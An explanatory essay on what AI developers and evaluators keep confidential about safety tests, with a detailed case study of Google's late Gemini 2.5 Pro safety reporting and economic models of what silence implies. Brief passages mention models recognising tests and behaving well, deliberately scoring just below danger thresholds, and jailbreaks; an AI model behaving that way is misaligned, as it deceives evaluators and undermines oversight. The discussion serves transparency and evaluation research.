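# Confidentiality of AI safety evaluations and what outsiders can infer from it

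## What is kept private in AI safety testing, and the reasons given

Companies that develop advanced AI models run safety evaluations, which test for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. Developers report some of these tests in a system card (some call it a "model card"), which also describes the model's safeguards and known problems. Some developers also write risk reports, which use evidence to argue how much risk their models pose. Outside evaluators test models or review developers' evidence, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else is an outsider and has only public information.

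Public information about AI safety tests has large gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, says this information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. The paper also says that many of the missing details are legitimately confidential. These claims are compatible because different reasons for secrecy apply to different parts of a test.

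### The parts of a test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a person with little training break into a water company's computers. Its staff build a mock network and hide forty files in it, each reachable through a different security weakness. They connect the model to a command line, give it ten tries at each file, and have a program check whether it found the file. They agree beforehand that finding twenty or more files would count as dangerous. The model finds thirteen. In the system card, the developer reports the result in one sentence, which says that the model did not reach the developer's threshold for concern.

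The evaluation protocol is the full plan of an AI safety test. The developer can separately publish or withhold each part of the protocol and the record of what happened during the test.

| Part | In the example | What an outsider cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The forty weaknesses and their solutions | Whether the test resembles a real break-in |
| Model version | An early version or the final one, with or without safeguards | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
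| Elicitation (the effort to bring out the model's full ability) | The prompts, the command line, any extra training | Whether the model could have done better |
| Number of attempts | Ten per file | What the score means |
| Scoring | A program looks for the file | Whether near misses count, and how often the program errs |
| Danger threshold | Twenty files, fixed beforehand | Whether the company moved the line afterwards |
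| Raw transcripts | Everything the model wrote and did | Whether it failed through inability, refusal or a broken tool |
| Results | Thirteen files | How close the model came |

The number of attempts greatly affects what a result implies about a model's capability. If the model has a 10% chance of finding a given file on any one try, its chance of finding that file at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Finding thirteen files on single tries would therefore suggest a far more capable model than finding thirteen on the best of ten.

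The result is also subject to chance. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions) of 74% to 89%. The same calculation for thirteen files out of forty gives roughly 20% to 48%. The top of that range is only slightly below the example's danger threshold of 50%, but a reader who has only the reassuring sentence in the system card cannot know that.

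The choice of model version can also make results misleading. A developer may test a model only with its safeguards switched on, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that such a model looks less dangerous than it might be once someone finds a jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards). *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests of any kind, includes a question about whether evaluators left out runs on earlier versions. If evaluators tested five versions and reported only one, the score could be accurate and still give the wrong impression.

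### Four parties who might learn too much

A developer may keep part of a protocol private to hide it from the tested model and its successors, from people who would misuse it, from rival companies, or from the public and its regulators. In the example, the model should not see the forty weaknesses before the test, and criminals should not get the prompts that overcame its refusals. A rival would like to know which tools and extra training made the model perform well. The public mostly needs the score, the threshold and enough about the method to interpret them.

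Anything published reaches criminals as well as the public, so a developer with a sound reason to keep the prompts from criminals keeps them from the public too. Developers also tend to give several reasons together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one company promises to publish information about evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and "to protect commercially sensitive information". If a number is missing from that company's reports, outsiders can't tell which of the two reasons explains the omission.

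### The reasons, and how far each one reaches

An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. The clearest example comes from tests on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. ISED points out that these may need questions paired with detailed correct answers about how to make a weapon, so the answer key would also serve as instructions for making one. In jailbreak tests, the hazard is the prompts that worked. The risk of such harm justifies withholding hazardous tasks, answer keys, successful attack prompts and many transcripts. In their place, ISED asks evaluators to publish how they built and validated the dataset, some metadata and perhaps some harmless synthetic examples. *STREAM (ChemBio)* likewise allows a third party's statement to replace details that would be against the public interest to reveal. The risk seldom justifies withholding the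 model version or the number of attempts, which in most cases would be of almost no use to an attacker. Whether it justifies withholding results is less clear, since criminals could learn which model to try from a report that it writes working attacks.

Contamination is the leak of test questions into a model's training data, after which a score no longer measures ability. The remedy is to keep questions and answers off the internet. ISED thinks that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test set to make much difference, because developers can use whatever is public to generate further training material. The proportion needed is still in dispute. Contamination is not a reason to withhold scores, or to keep questions private after the developer retires the test. It can also be a reason to keep questions from the developer, which is best placed to train on them, and ISED suggests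 that impartial third parties should hold the unpublished ones.

A related worry is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model that had read a description of the mock water network during training might recognise it later and behave well because it is being tested. This would justify withholding the features that could reveal a test environment, and perhaps the methods for catching a model that misbehaves. The secrecy could last longer than contamination justifies for a question set, because developers reuse such methods from one model to the next. The worry might also justify withholding the threshold, if a model could deliberately score just below it. It would not justify withholding the result, or keeping the test design from a regulator who stores it securely.

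Security is more a reason to limit access than to limit publication. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of letting outsiders examine a model closely. Evaluators who can retrain the model, or study the filters that screen its answers, learn how to get round those filters, and that knowledge could leak. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models and reviews developers' risk reports, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its public-facing systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR called these near misses. Such incidents justify care with credentials, model files and the workings of safeguards, but they don't justify withholding results such as how many files the model found.

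Developers keep trade secrets private so that competitors cannot use them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute (the computing power a developer uses) and training information as commercially sensitive material that the company will not share publicly. The same reason often applies to elicitation, because the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance in a test could also improve a competitor's product. It rarely applies to the score, and it does not apply to the threshold or the number of attempts.

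In tests of how much AI speeds up AI research inside a company, the same numbers can be both evidence about risk and a trade secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim has a safety rationale as well as a commercial one, since a faster race may be more dangerous, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings described the same overlap between intellectual property and risk evidence, and the arguments and redactions that result.

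Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic keeps customer data off limits even to METR staff who work inside the company. Privacy is a good reason to withhold transcripts of real conversations, but not transcripts from the mock water network, where no customer took part. It should not usually be a reason to withhold counts of how often the developer's monitoring caught a problem.

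Reuters lists legally privileged information as off limits too. Privilege generally protects communications between a company and its lawyers, but a test result does not become privileged just because a lawyer has read it. Companies may also fear that a preliminary score could be used in a lawsuit as proof that they knew of a danger. Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk of reputational damage if worrying model behaviour became public. Fear of lawsuits and fear of embarrassment deserve the least deference as reasons for secrecy, because they keep information from the public, courts and regulators, whom the tests are meant to protect. Developers will seldom give either reason openly when they can cite an information hazard instead.

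### Who sees what

Because anyone can read what is published, developers and evaluators have turned to showing sensitive material to a few people who can then report on it. Information therefore passes from group to group, and each group sees less than the one before.

The developer can see everything, while an outside evaluator sees only what its agreement allows. Charnock and colleagues divide what an evaluator gets into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole system and lets the evaluator retrain it. Information can range from almost nothing to internal test results and details of the training data. Time ranges from none before release to more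 than twenty working days; Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, two outside evaluators, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shortfall in any of these makes an evaluator more likely to miss a dangerous ability that the model has. A report that an outside evaluator found no cause for concern is therefore weak evidence until the reader knows how much access, information and time the evaluator had.

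Governments may receive details that no one would publish, such as working jailbreaks, and under some laws they receive reports that the public never sees. British and American government testers have also examined models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these testers found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

Outsiders get only the information that is not kept private, plus the model itself once it is on sale. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations and labels each one as a partnership or as having no company involvement. It labels the tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. Testing without the developer's help avoids the confidentiality agreement, but for most commercial models, testers then face the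 same safeguards and usage limits as ordinary customers, and the testing comes too late to affect the release.

The chain has critics who accept that some information needs to stay secret. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objected that focusing on closed-door testing by a few chosen organisations ignores the benefits of openness. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that financial auditors can work in private because everyone agrees on what a balance sheet should contain, whereas there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator who reviews private evidence therefore has to use judgment that nobody else can learn from or correct. This argument seems right for loss-of-control risk, but it has less force for the water-company test, where an auditor could confirm that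 the model found thirteen files.

### An evaluator's duties: METR's rules

METR has published an outline of its confidentiality rules as they stood on 17 February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". Only the researchers directly involved may know the most restricted information, which concerns what unreleased models can do, when METR will test them, and which developer they come from. Each of these models gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. They call its developer "the playful-panda lab". Only those working on a test can see the model's answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's software.

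Under METR's policy, staff may not comment on a developer on the basis of non-public information. They may point out that a company's published safety framework lacks some component, or that one company's model outperformed another's on METR's tasks. METR asks them to avoid broad statements, such as that no developer is anywhere near a certain capability, except in official communications. New staff practise on mock questions. METR also warns staff about slips such as leaving calendar entries visible on a meeting-room display, or betting on public prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

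The list of slips also includes confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. If a journalist asked every month whether METR was testing a particular company's next model, and staff said "no" whenever that was true, the journalist could infer from the first "no comment" that testing had begun. Staff can protect the secret only by giving the same non-answer whether or not METR is testing the model.

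The effect on a reader can be put as arithmetic. Let B stand for "METR has found something alarming in an unreleased model". On hearing nothing, a reader should multiply the odds of B by

P(silence | B) / P(silence | not B).

While a model remains secret, confidentiality rules make silence from evaluators almost certain, whether or not they found something worrying. Silence should therefore barely change a reader's beliefs, either towards comfort or towards alarm, and "METR would have said something" is a poor argument. METR may not have had access to the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, without the formal commitments METR thought third-party evaluators should have.

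Even published reports leave out some information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. Each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR marked redactions only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, explaining that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this voluntarily, and it stands by its conclusions. Still, if a criticism does not appear in the report, that is only weak evidence that METR had none.

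### Do developers also hoard safety research?

A related complaint is about research on how to make models safer, rather than tests of a particular model. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user richbc, uses the term "safety hoarding" for the suspected practice of holding back important safety findings for commercial gain, and suggests several motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ahead when regulation tightens. It might want to avoid questions about why it doesn't use a safety technique that it found too expensive. Or it might not want to publicise a problem it cannot solve.

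The post states with confidence that leading developers keep some safety research internal, but its explanations are much more tentative. It suggests that dull reasons, chiefly the time it takes to write a paper, probably account for most of it. The evidence on motives is anecdotal and mixed. One OpenAI researcher said that the company publishes most of its work on extreme risks, while a former colleague recalled pushback against publishing such work. Researchers at Anthropic described themselves as largely free to publish. The strongest evidence is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, summarised in the post, that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The report also said that former staff saw particular caution over papers that might help competitors or show its Gemini models in a poor light. This supports a commercial motive for delaying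 research in general. The post has no direct evidence from AI companies for more elaborate motives, such as saving up safety techniques until regulation arrives. Its closest parallel is a study of self-driving cars, in which people in the industry described safety knowledge as a private competitive asset.

Anthropic's explanation for its redactions in November 2026 openly confirmed that concern about rivals affects what the public may read about risk, so outsiders no longer have to guess about that. But those redactions covered evidence about how fast AI research is moving inside the company. They do not show that any developer is withholding a method that would make other companies' models safer.

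## What silence tells an outsider: Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

Google released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card. For three weeks, outsiders could read that the model beat its rivals on standard benchmarks, but not whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Google was free to publish whatever results it had, so its silence might have meant more than that of an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, who stays silent whatever the findings. Google has since published its results, so readers can compare them with what outsiders inferred that spring.

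### The missing system card

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes Google's earlier promises to report on the safety of its models. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering dangerous capabilities as far as it was responsible to disclose them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be public about its risk assessments, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It also promised to explain what part governments and other outsiders played. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, acknowledged an argument that the White House promise did not require a report on the day of release.

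Within days of Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* complained that outsiders did not know whether Google had run any safety evaluations. This was a careful inference, since the article did not claim that the model was dangerous. On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, and that a report was "forthcoming". (Assurance evaluations are tests by staff outside the team that built the model.) A week later there was still no report. Google also did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

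Google published the first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April. It gave figures for how often the model broke Google's content rules. It listed tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks, among those conducted "prior to release", but gave no results from them. Google promised to publish a separate report on dangerous capabilities soon.

Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. In the same article, Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations. Google might still not have finished its safety testing, or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding results until it released the model to all its users. Google had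 published nothing that showed which explanation was correct.

### What later documents showed

TIME reported that a fuller safety document followed on 28 April, more than a month after the model's release. By 9 May an updated edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contained the missing results. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds to give advance warning. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and deception, and found that it had not reached a critical level in any of them. The model had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

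Google wrote in the May card that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The company tries to set its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, any model it builds before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. On that reasoning, Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro without waiting for full results on the model itself. But the reasoning is weakest when a new model is a large advance on the last one, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's June technical report, gives marked improvements "across the board" as the reason for running the full set of tests.

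Google's wording also changed between April and May. The May card put the Frontier Safety Framework tests in their own section and no longer described them as done before release. The change may have been only editorial, and it doesn't prove that the tests were late. Google's summary of the results doesn't include the test dates.

The results changed over the following weeks. The table shows how many hacking challenges the model solved, out of what appears to be the same set of 48.

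| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy (8) | Medium (28) | Hard (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released 25 March | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Released 6 May | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Versions up to 5 June | 7 | 14 | 6 |

The technical report adds that Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, while earlier models had 10 to 30, and that a single success was enough to count. Some of its lead over them may therefore come from the extra attempts. Figures for the same model could also change between reports. In April, Google reported that the March version broke the company's content rules for images 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, after revising its tests, it put the difference at 0.8 points and warned that the two sets of figures were not directly comparable.

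Outside testing groups, which Google did not name, came later still. According to the technical report, they had several weeks of black-box access to the 6 May version, released six weeks after the public began using the model. They judged it capable at cybersecurity tasks but found its answers on chemical and biological weapons too general to enable an attacker.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers for each release and give the exact dates of their work. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that "Gemini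 2.5 is no exception". TIME's article on the letter established that the institute had no access to the model before release. Both statements can be true, because Google did not say when the institute tested the model.

### OpenAI's reason for publishing nothing

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's first card, and said it would not publish a safety report for the model. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which the company would have held the model back. Outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's added capability had raised those risks past that level.

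OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April, provided a partial answer. Neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If o3 was at least as good as GPT-4.1 at everything relevant, GPT-4.1 was probably below those thresholds too. This is a reasonable inference about GPT-4.1's capabilities, but not about how readily it would comply with a harmful request, because a less capable model can also have weaker safeguards.

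Outsiders could test GPT-4.1's compliance themselves because it was on sale. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that sells such testing, found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass its safeguards and allow misuse. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding problems, but later scores partly supported its result. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, worse than o3 and GPT-4o-mini. It scored much better, 0.96, on jailbreak prompts written by people. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

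### Practice since then

In May 2025, within two months of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google took a different approach with an enhanced reasoning mode called Deep Think. It announced the mode in a post also titled *Gemini 2.5* and said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice before making it widely available. Readers had no evaluation results, but Google had told them why, and most of them could not yet use the mode.

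By 2026 both companies routinely published system cards for their main models. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has a card for Gemini 3 Pro dated 18 November 2025, the day the model was released, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro dated 19 February 2026. These are the dates of the latest updates, so outsiders cannot tell from the list whether every card was on time. Google DeepMind also published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, Google says that the model reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

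OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 covers smaller versions as well as the main ones. OpenAI lists one of the smaller versions as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family, which had no card. OpenAI continued to publish cards in 2026. Publishing is no longer wholly voluntary for either company, since some laws require it.

### Bayes' rule applied to silence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The figures here are invented. Suppose that 100 models come out and that 20 of them have a bad result in a safety test. Developers stay silent about 90% of the bad results and 50% of the fine ones. Readers then face 18 silent developers with bad results and 40 with fine ones, so the chance that a silent developer has a bad result is

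P(bad | silence) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 31%.

Silence has raised the probability of a bad result from 20% to 31%. That is a reason to ask questions, though a fine result is still more than twice as likely.

Suppose instead that developers have a policy of keeping nearly everything secret, and stay silent about 95% of bad results and 90% of fine ones. Then 19 developers with bad results and 72 with fine ones are silent, so the probability that a silent developer has a bad result is 19/91, or about 21%, compared with 20% for all developers. The reader learns almost nothing from silence in this case, as with METR's silence about unreleased models.

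If publishing becomes standard practice, silence becomes more informative. Suppose only 5% of developers with fine results stay silent, while half of those with bad results do. By the same arithmetic, the probability of a bad result after silence is then 10/14, or about 71%. A missing card in 2026 is therefore stronger evidence of a bad result than one was in early 2025, when late or thin reports were fairly common. OpenAI had published its card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's.

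Silence can also become more informative with time. On the day of release, many developers with fine results may still be writing them up. Suppose that 20 out of 100 developers have bad results, and that after three weeks 60% of those 20 are still silent, compared with 20% of the other 80. Then 12 of the 28 silent developers, or about 43%, have bad results. Critics of Google therefore had better grounds for suspicion in mid-April than in the week after the release.

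### Why everyone should publish, in theory

The weakness of the Bayesian calculation is that someone has to supply the two rates of silence. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed how to derive them from the developer's own interests. Both papers studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove its quality or say nothing, but cannot lie. The resulting prediction is called unravelling.

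Suppose every model has a safety score, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Its developer knows the score, can publish it for free in a form that readers can check, and wants readers to think as well of the model as possible. Readers know all of this.

If nobody publishes, readers assume that each model has the average score of 0.5. Developers whose models scored higher than that gain by publishing, so they do. The remaining scores lie between 0 and 0.5, so readers lower their estimate for silent developers to 0.25. Developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 then publish too, and readers lower their estimate to 0.125. After ten such rounds, the estimate is below 0.0005. As long as the silent developers' scores differ, the best of them are above the group's average and gain by publishing, so in the end only the developer of the worst model stays silent.

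A reader who applied this argument in March 2025 would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst possible result. If Google's later reports are accurate, that conclusion was badly wrong, so at least one of the assumptions must have failed. Google did want a good reputation for its model. But the argument also requires that outsiders can check the company's figures, and they had to trust Google's account of its own tests. More important, publication took time and work, and nobody outside knew whether Google had a complete result to publish.

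### When publication has a cost

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), asked what happens when publishing costs the seller something, for example by helping competitors. Call the cost c and measure it on the same scale as the safety score. A developer with score x gets x − c by publishing. If all developers below some cut-off t stay silent, readers give each of them the average of that group, which is t/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two, so

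t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

Developers hide every score below 2c, and the hidden scores average c, so readers should judge silence less harshly when the cost of publishing is higher. At a cost of 0.1, a fifth of developers are silent and their scores average 0.1, so silence is still very bad news. At a cost of 0.3, three-fifths are silent and their scores average 0.3. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no developer gains by publishing, and a hidden score may be anything from terrible to excellent.

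The disadvantage of publishing has to be one that the developer would face whatever the result was. Fear of embarrassment over a low score does not count, because it depends on the score, and the model already includes a developer's wish to hide a low one. The disadvantage must also come from publishing the specific item that is missing. For example, the danger of releasing hazardous questions is not a disadvantage of publishing a reassuring result.

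The time and work needed to prepare a report are a more plausible explanation for the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay than an information hazard or a trade secret. Google published the hacking scores and its conclusions about weapons within about six weeks, and nothing had happened in the meantime to make them less hazardous or less useful to a rival. Preparing a report takes staff away from other work, and holding a model back until the report is ready gives competitors a few weeks' advantage. These reasons can explain a short silence, but they become less convincing every week. For OpenAI, the main obstacle with GPT-4.1 was presumably the effort of testing and documenting a model it regarded as secondary, but that effort can't have been prohibitive, because the company published a full card for two other models in the same week.

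### When there may have been no test

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), dropped a different assumption. In his model, publication is free, but the seller may have no information to publish and cannot prove that it has none. Outsiders then can't tell a developer that is withholding a bad result from one that never ran the test.

Let p be the chance that a developer ran no test. Models without a test have an average score of 0.5, like models in general. Among developers that did test, those with scores below a cut-off t stay silent, and their average is t/2. Readers give every silent developer the average of the combined group, and at the cut-off this must equal t:

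[p × ½ + (1 − p) × t × t/2] / [p + (1 − p) × t] = t.

The solution is t = √p / (1 + √p), where t is the cut-off score and p is the share of developers that ran no test. If a quarter ran no test, the cut-off is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Half of all developers are then silent, and half of those are hiding a score below one third. Even if only 1% ran no test, the cut-off is about 0.09, and nine out of ten silent developers are hiding a bad result.

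Dye's assumption best fits the early weeks of the Gemini case, because the critics' main complaint was that they could not tell whether tests had taken place. Google reduced that doubt on 2 April by saying it had tested the model. It named development and assurance evaluations but did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, which readers most needed to hear about. The April card did mention those tests, but the explanation in May relied on the results for Gemini 2.0, which made their timing uncertain again.

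Bayes' rule can take account of this third possibility. With invented figures again, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Google has a bad result, a 60% chance that it has a fine one, and a 30% chance that it hasn't finished testing. Suppose the chance of silence is 90% with a bad result, 40% with a fine one, and 100% with unfinished tests. After hearing nothing, the reader should put the three possibilities at about 14%, 38% and 48%. The chance of a bad result has risen by only about 4 percentage points, while the chance that testing is unfinished has risen by about 18, so critics who took the silence as a sign of unfinished testing were reasoning well.

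Dye's model omits two features of AI testing. First, it treats a lack of information as bad luck, but a developer decides whether and when to run a test. A company that expects an awkward result could delay the test and then say truthfully that it has nothing to report. Second, the lack of a test is itself a failing if the company promised to assess its AI model before release. Readers may then be right to think worse of the company without thinking worse of the AI model's abilities. The rules can even add to readers' doubt about whether an outside assessment took place, by allowing the company not to announce it.

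### Whether readers are suspicious enough

In all of these models, readers are assumed to draw the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people do so in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show the number to a second player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

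In theory, the game should unravel completely. Senders with a 5 reveal it, then those with a 4, and so on, until receivers treat silence as a 1. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. Receivers lowered their guesses after silence, but on average they still guessed higher than the hidden numbers. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so those who stayed silent did so knowingly. Receivers' overestimates shrank when players received repeated feedback about the hidden numbers.

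A worked example shows how such trust lets senders benefit from silence. If every sender with a 1 or a 2 stays silent, the correct guess after silence is 1.5. A receiver who ignores the silence guesses 3, the average of all five numbers. A sender with a 2 does better by staying silent whenever the guess would be above 2, so the unravelling stops there.

The result supports only a modest claim about the Gemini case, because the subjects were people playing for small sums in a laboratory, not an AI company's customers or regulators. Journalists and lawmakers who follow AI closely were suspicious, and some were very suspicious. Most people who used the model probably never looked for a model card. If their trust mattered more to Google than the critics' opinion, silence did the company little harm. Feedback in this field is also slow and patchy. When results do arrive and are mostly reassuring,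 as they were for Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers may worry less about the next silence, even though it could have a different cause.

### The explanations that outsiders could not exclude

By mid-April 2025, at least four explanations for the missing Gemini results were still possible. Google might have had a bad result, or fine results but no time to write them up. It might have been following a rule that tied publication to the type of release, or it might not have finished the tests.

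The documents from May and June are evidence against a seriously bad result, as far as one trusts Google's own scoring, but they don't rule out selective publication. The figures in the April card were mostly favourable, while the least favourable finding, on the alert threshold for cyberattacks, came out later. That order could mean that Google published good news first, or only that hacking tests take longer than automated checks of content rules.

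The type of release is a weaker explanation for the silence than it first appears, because Google published both its first card and its dangerous-capability results while the model was still a preview. Google labelled the March version "experimental" and later versions a "preview", and said that a full technical report would come once for each model family, after general release. A fixed rule of this kind would make silence uninformative, like the blanket secrecy policy above. OpenAI's explanation, "not a frontier model", has a similar problem. It would be a good reason for silence if OpenAI had announced the rule beforehand and applied it whatever the tests found, but according to CyberScoop, the company had published safety reports for earlier models of the same kind.

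Haste and unfinished testing best fit the silence, and they may both be true. Google relied on its Gemini 2.0 results and outside testers arrived after release, which suggests that Google was content to let the public use the model before it had all the evidence. Outsiders could have learned this in March if Google had disclosed when it ran each set of tests and on which version.

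## Secrecy in experimental science and in drug trials

Google decided when the public would see its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scientists are not supposed to have that choice, although they also hide information while they work, sometimes from their colleagues. Drug companies run experiments to scientific standards, but have often treated the full results as private property.

### Merton's norm

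The classic statement of openness in science is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four norms to which scientists hold one another. Under the norm he called "communism", a discovery belongs to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," he wrote. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Merton observed that people admire Cavendish's talent but disapprove of his silence, even though he had no ulterior motive.

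Self-interest usually supports the norm, because scientists get recognition only for what they communicate. Publication also lets other experts check the work. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because of this checking, and saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually honest. He expected more abuse where experts deal mainly with lay people, who can't tell a sound claim from a false one. He also thought the norm conflicts with commercial ownership, and quoted an American court ruling of 1897 that a person who has invented something "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public".

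### The planted signal of September 2010

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space and time that Albert Einstein predicted in 1916. By 2010 nobody had detected one directly. Two American observatories, together called LIGO, and an Italian one called Virgo searched for them by measuring minute changes in the distance between mirrors. At that precision, a fault or a vibration can look like a gravitational wave, and hundreds of researchers badly wanted to find one.

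In 2009 the LIGO and Virgo collaborations agreed to let a few of their own members plant false signals in the data, a procedure called blind injection. According to LIGO's account, this team could add no signals, one, or several, and would keep a record of what it had done in a sealed envelope until the analysts had finished their searches. Two members of the collaboration, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, say in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that the team had about five people and that even much of the top management did not know what it had done. The team could fake a gravitational wave by nudging a mirror with a magnetic field. This left traces in certain data channels, which everyone else had promised not to read.

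On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up a strong signal with the rising "chirp" expected from two collapsed stars spiralling into each other. Kanner's phone woke him at 2:40 in the morning. After half an hour on a conference call, he and eight colleagues pointed robotic telescopes at the part of the sky the signal seemed to come from. They knew it might be a fake but had agreed to treat it as real.

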